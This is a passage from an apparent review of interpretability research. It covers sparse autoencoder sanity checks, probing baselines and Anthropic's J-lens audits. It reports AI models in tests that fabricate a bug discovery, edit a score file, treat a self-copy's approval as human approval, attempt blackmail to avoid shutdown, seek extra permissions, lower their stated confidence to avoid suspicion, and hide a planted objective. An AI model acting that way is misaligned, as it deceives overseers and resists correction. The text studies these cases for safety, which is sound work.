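Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they were judging their own explanations. A label can sound right and still be worthless, because people and language models can find a pattern in almost any set of examples. Some researchers have therefore tested whether a method gives different results on a trained network than on an untrained one, or whether its explanations do better on a practical task than a simpler tool that explains nothing.

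### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They compared trained models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with copies that Pythia's developers had saved before training, and with versions whose weights were random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they gave every token in the trained model a new random vector each time it appeared, which left nothing consistent for an SAE to find.

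They sampled 100 entries from each SAE. As in the tests on SAE errors, a language model described each entry and then used the description to judge where the entry was active. In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

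The result is less strange once you look at the entries. One entry from a random version of the largest model is active on the word "tasks". Another is active on "Stark", whether the text is about the Starkville symphony orchestra or about Tony Stark. A random transformer still starts from the same vector whenever it meets the same token, so traces of the token survive in its activations. The mathematics is simple when a random matrix M multiplies an activation vector h, which is a sum of features as before:

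Mh = f₁(Mw₁) + f₂(Mw₂) + f₃(Mw₃) + …

Multiplying h by M changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so if h was a sum of a few features, Mh is too. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random MLP may also preserve this structure or even increase it, though they don't settle which effect matters in a full transformer. The label "active on the word 'tasks'" is then correct, but it describes the text, not anything the network learned.

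Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had entries that were active on many different tokens and also had a description that predicted where they would be active.

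These results undermine the use of an average label score as evidence that a dictionary has found learned features. They don't show that it has found none, and Heap and colleagues don't claim this. They also don't undermine the better intervention experiments. Swapping a random network's Texas features for California ones could not make it answer "Sacramento", because it has no knowledge of state capitals.

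### Random parts inside the dictionary

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and makes part of the dictionary random instead. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed every entry's direction at random and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they let the directions move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. They also tried fixing the encoder weights.

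The dictionary with restricted movement did almost as well as an ordinary SAE. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It was also competitive on a test of editing facts, in which the researchers copy some entries' strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 with larger numbers of active entries, and the restricted ones scored up to 0.78.

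But 37 degrees allows a lot of freedom. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions there typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. An entry that moves 37 degrees towards a real feature raises that similarity to 0.6, so it can learn a great deal while staying "near" its random start. The fully fixed directions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse. They explained 58 per cent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, so training the directions does improve the results.

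The exception is detecting known concepts, such as a text's sentiment or language. When researchers picked the single dictionary entry that best detected each concept, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. A report that an SAE "has a feature for" a concept therefore means little until someone has run the same search on a random dictionary.

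The researchers describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests evaluation methods on artificial data with known features. It uses 35 trained SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. It adds controls that should do badly, including SAEs with random weights and one with shuffled directions, and an oracle that has the true directions and exact strengths for 4,096 of the features. A benchmark is no use for choosing between trained SAEs if it can't distinguish the shuffled SAE from the oracle.

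### Training again and rewording the sentence

A complete list of a network's parts shouldn't depend on who makes it, but SAEs don't meet this standard. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and many entries in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries likewise had no match after retraining.

The second SAE may have learned a feature even when none of its entries matches the first SAE's. Suppose two entries, one from each SAE, start from perpendicular random directions, and each moves 37 degrees towards the same feature, which is perpendicular to both. Each entry then has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, but their similarity with each other is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and a comparison of directions would probably treat them as unrelated. The two dictionaries might also be too small to hold every feature, and so contain different ones.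 Even if one of these explanations is right, anyone who claims that a particular entry is part of the model would first have to show that it wasn't an accident of one training run.

Small changes in the input are another test of stability. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, listed the 20 strongest features for a sentence, reworded it and made the list again. They measured the overlap like this:

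overlap = features on both lists / features on at least one list

An overlap of 0.37 means that just under 11 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.78 means that between 17 and 18 do. The table gives the mean over all layers for two of the five models studied.

| Model and dictionary | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Sentence rephrased by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
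| GPT-2, SAEs | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoders | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAEs | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoders | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Changing a single word in the input replaces nearly half of the strongest features in GPT-2's SAEs. GPT-2's transcoders are much steadier than its SAEs, but in Gemma 2 2B the SAEs are steadier, so neither the model nor the type of dictionary alone explains the instability. Ladner and Althoff describe the figures as upper bounds on stability, since some other rewording might change more features.

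A dictionary ought to show a change when the model itself responds differently. GPT-2 is a weak model, and Ladner and Althoff report that its most likely next token changed on 21 per cent of the paraphrases that swapped in one synonym. An unchanged list of features would have been misleading for those sentences. Some of the synonyms may not have meant quite the same thing as the original words, since the researchers took them from a standard word list. The top-20 cut-off also makes small changes look bigger, because the 20th and 21st features may be almost equally strong. A fairer measure would compare the change in the features with the change in the activations they are supposed to describe.

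Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE for the middle of GPT-2 to reconstruct activations closely across a whole region around each sentence, and used a verification program to prove an upper limit on its error. Retraining cut this limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive every change in the region. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, as with the proofs for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and here the region includes blends of word vectors that no actual sentence would produce.

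### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Practical tasks avoid some of these problems because their right answers are known. Researchers have mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a chosen property. An ordinary probe learns a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, while an SAE probe learns a weighted sum of the strengths of a few dictionary entries. If the entries are real concepts, an SAE probe should be less likely to fit coincidences in its training examples, especially when it has few examples.

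Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and measured how often a probe ranked a true example above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They then used held-out data to select the best method, either from five ordinary methods or from those five plus SAE probes.

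With plenty of training data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. Having an extra probe to choose from can lower performance. Suppose the ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both the spare data and the new data, while the SAE probe scores 0.91 on the spare data by luck and 0.88 on the new data. Choosing the SAE probe would lower the score on new data by 0.02. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using very few examples, very unequal classes or deliberately wrong labels. SAE probes brought no average improvement under any of these conditions.

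On the whole, they also generalised worse to data that differed in kind from the training data. One entry detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64, because the entry was barely active on any language but English. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not include this limitation.

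An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its probes took the highest strength of each entry anywhere in the text, and the ordinary probes they competed with took the highest value of each coordinate. The first operation makes sense, because it asks whether a concept came up at any point. The second makes very little, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a better ordinary probe that learns which tokens to consult:

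score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + a₃(v · h₃) + …

Each h is the activation at one token, v is the direction the probe looks for, and the a's are learned attention weights that add up to 1. SAE probes that used the whole text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6 per cent of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. The comparison covered only a sample of the tasks, so the drop amounts to a handful of them. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

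SAEs did better at exposing faults in the data. One entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of sentences that linguists use to test grammar. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, this single entry was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. But the probe could also have led researchers to the bad labels, since most of the sentences it marked as ungrammatical, contrary to their labels, really were ungrammatical.

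### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test on a safety-relevant task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with disguises that were not in the training data.

Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE entry could fit the training examples, but a combination of about 20 could. That combination also worked on new prompts of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. So the SAE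 had lost some of the relevant information, and a better choice of entries couldn't have recovered it.

The team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs, though it didn't call them useless. It wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and that the field had probably put too much into them. The probing results alone would not have been enough to prompt this decision, but other groups had failed to beat baselines when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer them, and the few clear successes came from rather contrived settings. The company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, which suggests that the team continued to think dictionaries were worth having.

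Sam Marks, who studies how to audit models, disagreed with the team about what its experiment showed. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations completely into human concepts might not give better probes, because a classifier built from a few sensible concepts need not generalise better than any other. On this view, the experiment tested a guess about how well such classifiers generalise. Kantamneni and colleagues concede nearly the same point about their own tests. Nanda, the team's leader, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse results from the SAE, but such a wide gap meant that it had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a basic concept for the model or because the SAEs are bad.

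Nanda's reply is persuasive about that SAE, particularly since the rebuilt activations had lost information. Marks is more convincing about what the ordinary probe's success means. He says a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability at all. It finds a direction that separates two sets of examples, without showing how the model computes that direction or uses it afterwards. MIRI's argument tends to conflate explaining a mechanism with detecting its output. The mechanism that recognises a harmful request is still unexplained, but engineers can detect its output very accurately and with little compute.

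They can do so only because they have thousands of labelled examples. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where such examples are hard to get. For instance, it may be difficult to collect data that distinguishes a model that tells people what it believes from one that tells them what they already think. Another participant in the exchange doubted that this would come up in practice if people put as much effort into creating the data as into interpretability. Marks's worry looks more serious for a system that knows more than its examiners, because the examiners couldn't always label the examples.

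The exchange also showed that researchers had thought of SAEs differently from the start. Marks realised that many of his colleagues had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's features, which someone could then search for dangers. He grants that SAEs have fallen short of that hope. He thinks vague, approximate interpretability should already be useful if interpretability is ever going to be, so he accepts a tool that does "fancy clustering".

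### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply to the negative results by separating tasks where the concept is known in advance from tasks where it isn't. Someone who builds a probe for harmful intent, or steers a model towards a chosen subject, already knows the concept. Wu and others also used known concepts in their comparison, which covered 500 of them. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and plain prompting was better at making the model mention them. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction of an activation can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation.

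Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage when you don't yet know which concept you are looking for. If you want to know what makes people click on a headline, a probe can't help until you have thought of a candidate. An SAE supplies thousands of labeled candidates, and you can check which of them predict clicks. Their other main example is the research on Haiku, which found features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" without anyone having told the researchers to look for them. The distinction fits the record well. It also fits DeepMind's work, where SAE entries helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues aren't neutral, though, because one of them, Movva, helped develop the method for headlines.

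Discovery also needs baselines, and these are harder to design. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the formatting differences without SAEs, given more time. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one SAE entry separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the collection more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, so it would have given the same clue.

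Marks describes a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to use gender. He and his colleagues removed the SAE entries that a person judged to be about gender. In principle, this interpretability method had an advantage because it needed no examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. But somebody then found that simply deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks still thinks the interpretability method could succeed on harder problems where no such shortcut exists, but he is less confident than he was that it will.

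### Finding a fault and finding a hidden objective

Diagnosis is the kind of discovery that matters most for MIRI's argument, because the investigator starts with bad behaviour, or the suspicion of it, and has to find the cause. The Transluce repair that Yudkowsky applauded is a small example, in which the model had picked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The repair came entirely from studying the model's internals, which is how the researchers identified the activations to suppress. To test whether the internals were needed, you would also try telling the model that the numbers are decimals, and separately try suppressing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Random suppression might also work if the two answers were almost equally likely, because almost any disturbance could then change the model's choice.

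Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 was closer to a controlled comparison. Teams with different kinds of access to a model searched for an objective that researchers had planted in it. This tested the methods much better than a demonstration would, because the teams could fail and the organisers knew the right answer. Marks, who worked on the game, later listed it among the cases where a simple method had done surprisingly well. The method was semantic search, which finds texts by meaning rather than exact wording. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that this lowers the value of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs in particular.

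The game is therefore weak evidence that finding a hidden objective requires looking inside the model, though it is better evidence that outsiders can find one with the right materials. This kind of semantic search requires the training data, which AI companies rarely give to outsiders, and it works only if something in the data reveals the objective. If a model picked up an objective from how its answers were scored, and no document mentioned it, a text search would have much less to find.

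## Frontier models in use: what has been explained before release and after incidents

The auditing game tested investigators on a model whose fault the organisers had planted. With a commercial model, nobody has the right answers to check findings against. Investigators who look inside one before its release, or after it has behaved strangely, may detect that it represents a concept, such as "fake" while it reads some search results. They may also show that the concept influences an output by changing the concept and seeing the answer change. Fully explaining a behaviour is much harder, because it requires knowing the causes well enough to predict when the behaviour will happen again.

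Anthropic has published many cases in which it detected something inside its recent models, and fewer in which it showed that what it detected influenced the model. None of these cases fully explains something a commercial model did. Most come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports success rates on chosen prompts and shares of the model's activations, but not the share of Claude's behaviour that anyone can explain.

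### Reading activations as words

The paper's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what a model would become more likely to output if one of its activations changed slightly. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, much like the gradient in training. Here it contains the rate at which each number in the final layer changes with each number in an earlier layer.

Measurements from a single text can mislead. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British speaker discussing the Napoleonic Wars, where the concept "enemy" makes the word "France" more likely. Suppose that a small push along the "enemy" direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in that text and by 0 in nine others, while a push along the "France" direction raises it by 1 in all ten. Judging by the Napoleonic text alone, you would mistake the "enemy" direction for the "France" direction. Over all ten texts,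 the "enemy" direction raises the score by an average of 0.2 and the "France" direction by 1, so you would choose correctly.

Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand texts, and within each text over the effects on the current position and all later ones. This gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they apply it and then use the model's own final weights W to score the tokens:

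J = average of (change in final activation / change in h)

scores = W × rescaled(J × h)

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers give "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly. It works well in late layers and less well in earlier ones.

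Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the J-lens needs no training, and its directions come already labeled. It also takes little data and computing time to make. Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of these experts, Nanda, reports that making a J-lens with ten texts works almost as well as using a thousand. His team used four texts to make one for an open model with 397 billion weights, which took about an hour on eight chips.

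The labels are also the method's main limitation, because a concept without a one-token name has no direction of its own. "Prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a model with instructions planted in its input, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readouts and haven't measured how often this happens.

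### A tenth of the variance

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so with enough word directions you could build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations they can build this way the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model and mostly show the next token in the last few layers, so the interesting content lies in between.

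About 25 word directions are active at a typical position, but they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, when the model had read only one word of a list, "shark", its readout already included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When the words on a list were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read were present at any point across all layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

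J-space affects the model's answers more than its small share of the variance suggests. The researchers split the vector for each concept into a J-space part, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped in one part of another sport's vector before it answered. Swapping the J-space parts put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders.

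However, the researchers first scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling made it roughly four times its natural size relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that J-space directions are unusually effective for their size, but not that such a small part produces nearly all of a concept's effect at its natural strength.

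Measurements of the weights suggest why these directions are so effective. In the middle of the model, an MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions, but doesn't amplify the outputs of single neurons more than random directions. Some attention heads also seem to specialise in passing J-space content between positions. When the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of heads that did this best, the rate at which the model could report an inserted concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but its most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, who study AI consciousness, find the evidence on heads inconclusive because the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space.

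### Swapping one word for another

The researchers test whether "spider" plays a part in the answer by exchanging it for another animal. If an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.2 of "ant", they change it to 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leave the rest unchanged. The model then outputs 6 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The Texas and California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku was the same kind of experiment, but the new paper reports how often such swaps work. Over 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

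Swapping "spider" worked about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping "8", which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", and swapping it changed the answer directly, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth.

One swap can also change the answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer was the model's top answer in only 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words succeeded least often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match the tokens, but the researchers can't tell which.

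These are good demonstrations of influence, but they leave most of the mechanism unexplained. We learn that the model goes from webs to spider to eight, but not how it gets from webs to spider or which weights hold the fact that spiders have eight legs. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them, and says the J-lens clearly belongs with methods that find variables.

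### What the model does without the J-space

The clearest evidence of what lies outside the J-space comes from an experiment with a Spanish passage. The readout contained "Spanish" whatever task the model had to do with the text. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
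| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model must therefore have another representation of the passage's language, which it uses to write. Detecting "Spanish" in the readout would not have explained why the model was writing Spanish.

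In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places with no numbers in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared there, and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke the lines.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, writing sonnets and answering questions with an unstated intermediate step. It did much better at school mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably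 because the intermediate results were then in the text.

Scores on TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions, fell sharply without the J-space, while scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed. Perhaps the model needs the J-space to produce an answer but not to recognise one. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, and gives recalling simple facts as an example, which the TriviaQA result suggests is slightly oversimplified. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict in advance whether a given task will use the J-space.

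An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might become automatic with enough training and then run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does. The method is better suited to detecting behavior that a model has to work out than behavior that has become automatic.

### A partial replication

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Their results were mixed.

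- Swapping a word in the J-space changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- The experiments with several languages and with misspelled words worked.
- The bands of layers were visible but less distinct than in Claude.
- On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always did better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the experiment didn't show that the model used the concept.
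- The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda suspects that his questions with an unspoken step were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. He attributes the failures to possible mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. He is still persuaded by the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the J-lens can partly read. He says he already suspected this, so he needed less convincing than others might. Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, works through a small example on an open model, which at least shows that outsiders can try the method.

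Nanda's team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout at the end of ambiguous sentences. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases like this. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but when the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. The team chose its prompts by hand and used the strongest push that left the model coherent, and removing the tokens did little. If the result holds up, the concepts researchers can see in a model depend partly on which phrases its vocabulary contains.

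### Concepts detected in audits

Developers publish a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses a test in which the model chose to search for recent interpretability research. The tester returned fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 didn't mention these results and instead reported made-up progress. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the fabricated results, it gave "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison".

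They conclude that the model left the results out because it had recognised a prompt injection. Nanda was very impressed, because this explanation wouldn't have occurred to him. But the paper describes no experiment in which removing "injection" made the model mention the results, so this is a case of detection. Recognising a trick could also explain why the model ignored the results, but not why it invented better ones.

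Other examples come from pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to find a bug in the core of an operating system, the model failed and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. In another test, it was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the readout showed "manipulation". In a third, it had a copy of itself approve an action and then treated this as a person's approval. The readout showed "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message.

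Such words could easily mislead. In another example, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model silently replaced it with the right one. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned anything, which the researchers attribute to instructions that described the tool calls as private. A search for "hiding" across thousands of transcripts would have flagged this moment, although there was nothing yet to hide. Nanda expects many false positives when people use the J-lens to watch for deception.

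Models with a known fault provide a better test. The model from the auditing game had been trained to please a biased scoring program and to conceal that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" The logit lens did not show these words, and they never appeared in the readout of a version without the planted objective. The result is impressive because human teams had put so much effort into finding the objective. Nanda cautions that planting an objective can make a model represent the subject of its training all the time, while a model that acquired a fault naturally might not.

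Another deliberately corrupted model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for a harmless program to check credit card numbers, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout. These words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. The readout therefore detected the subject of the training, but couldn't by itself show whether the model would cheat.

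### From words to sentences

Researchers have to interpret a list of words, so some train a second model to describe activations in sentences. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers train this kind of model, called an activation verbaliser, by giving it another model's activations and rewarding correct statements about the text that produced them. A natural language autoencoder works more like a sparse autoencoder. One model turns an activation into a description, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations.

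Anthropic used a verbaliser for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model came across a file of correct answers. According to the blog, the verbaliser produced a description in which the model had found the answers unintentionally and would give the right answer with low confidence, because too much confidence "would look suspicious". The model then gave the right answer with low confidence.

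The description matches the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that it contains some truth. The match doesn't establish the motive, since a verbaliser that detected the answer file and the low confidence could have made up a plausible reason for them. The blog's author says that verbalisers make shameless guesses when they lack the information, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods can produce claims with no basis in the activations. The developer also often uses a copy of the same model as the interpreter, which is awkward if the question is whether that model can be trusted.

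Anthropic compared the methods by giving them to an AI agent that audits other models. In some settings the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders, but it did much worse at explaining why a model cheated on tasks or switched languages. Nanda finds the comparison useful but noisy. He isn't confident that the answers counted as correct were right, because he isn't sure the natural language autoencoders are reliable.

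### Interventions on misbehaviour

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Anthropic examined this in Sonnet 4.5 with a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the readout included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

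The researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words, including "scenario" and "simulation", and ran each of six versions of the test 30 times. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before. In most of the other 167, it refused on ethical grounds.

The J-space therefore seems to contain one of the causes of the good behaviour, but Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation for part of the effect. Removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word. A model that can't easily write "this is a test" in its reasoning is less likely to act on the idea, even if its internal recognition of the test is intact. To separate the two effects, the researchers could forbid the words in the output, leave the activations unchanged and count the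 blackmail attempts again. Even without this confound, the experiment wouldn't explain why the model attempted blackmail in those 13 runs and not in the other 167.

The system card for Mythos Preview addresses the same problem using an ordinary probe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated that the model recognised tests 8 to 17 per cent of the time. Suppressing the corresponding representations modestly increased some misbehaviour, such as following harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the recognition the suppression removed. The model's real tendencies are roughly what Anthropic measured if it removed everything, but could be much worse if it removed only a tenth.

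The same card reports that Mythos Preview sometimes tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure. Suppressing the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive, apparently because those features had been restraining it. The labels were right, but anyone who took them to mean that the features caused the misbehaviour, and suppressed them to stop it, would have made the model more dangerous. Unexpectedly, the model's representations of positive emotions also made harmful acts, such as deleting important data, more likely.

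The experiment that comes closest to explaining a whole behavioural change is one in which Anthropic caused the change itself. Researchers gave Haiku 4.5 unfinished tasks with a question added at the end, such as what the most honest next step would be. They trained the model only on its answers, which drew on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The model was more honest in later tests, even though those tests did not include the questions.

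| Test, scored from 0 (honest) to 1 | Original model | After training | Original, ethical words removed | Trained, ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a bug an agent had faked | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Serving a hidden deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing 176 word directions such as "ethical" and "truth" undid nearly all of the improvement, so the researchers can identify what it depended on. The second result is weaker than it looks, because removing the words also made the original model more deceptive, and the trained model's advantage over it fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must therefore depend on something else. Even the first result explains only a difference between two versions of a model, not why either of them is honest at all.

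### Short of a full account

A full account of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail test would have to show how the emails produced "threat" and "leverage", how these combined with the model's ethical objections and its suspicion that it was being tested, and what determined the outcome of each run. The J-lens provides part of this account, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the model relates them to each other.

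Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Nobody in this work has measured the gap for a frontier model. Variance is not a suitable measure, because a tenth of it has a large influence on reasoning and almost none on fluent writing. The 70 per cent success rate is not suitable either, because it covers 50 questions that the researchers wrote to have exactly one unspoken step.

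Nanda doesn't expect the J-lens to flag everything important that happens in a model, and adds in his commentary that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". He wants his team to build one for auditing Google's Gemini models and predicts that it will be moderately useful. He would use it mainly for what he calls model forensics, finding out why a model has done something suspicious. The J-lens could suggest explanations that investigators hadn't thought of, but he thinks it is less useful for the final step of checking whether an explanation is true.

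Nanda's commentary also helps explain why he finds written reasoning a convenient but fragile way to monitor models. A model can perform only a limited number of steps before it produces a token, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results, which people can read. Sonnet 4.5's mathematics results without the J-space fit this. But larger models can do more before they write anything, and he doesn't think monitoring their written reasoning will work forever.

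Astral Codex Ten describes a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6, whose design seemed to critics to make its written reasoning a less reliable record of its thinking. Some people suggested relying on interpretability if written reasoning failed, but alignment and interpretability experts replied that interpretability wasn't good enough yet.

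## Whether incomplete understanding makes superintelligence unsafe

Researchers can't yet use interpretability to confirm that today's chatbots are safe, but MIRI's conclusion is about superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares define as a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They write that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) finds this thesis unproven, though he also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

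If nobody can read a system's goals, nobody can confirm that they are good, but they might still be good. Opacity therefore implies only that the system's safety is unverified, and MIRI needs further claims to conclude that the system is unsafe.

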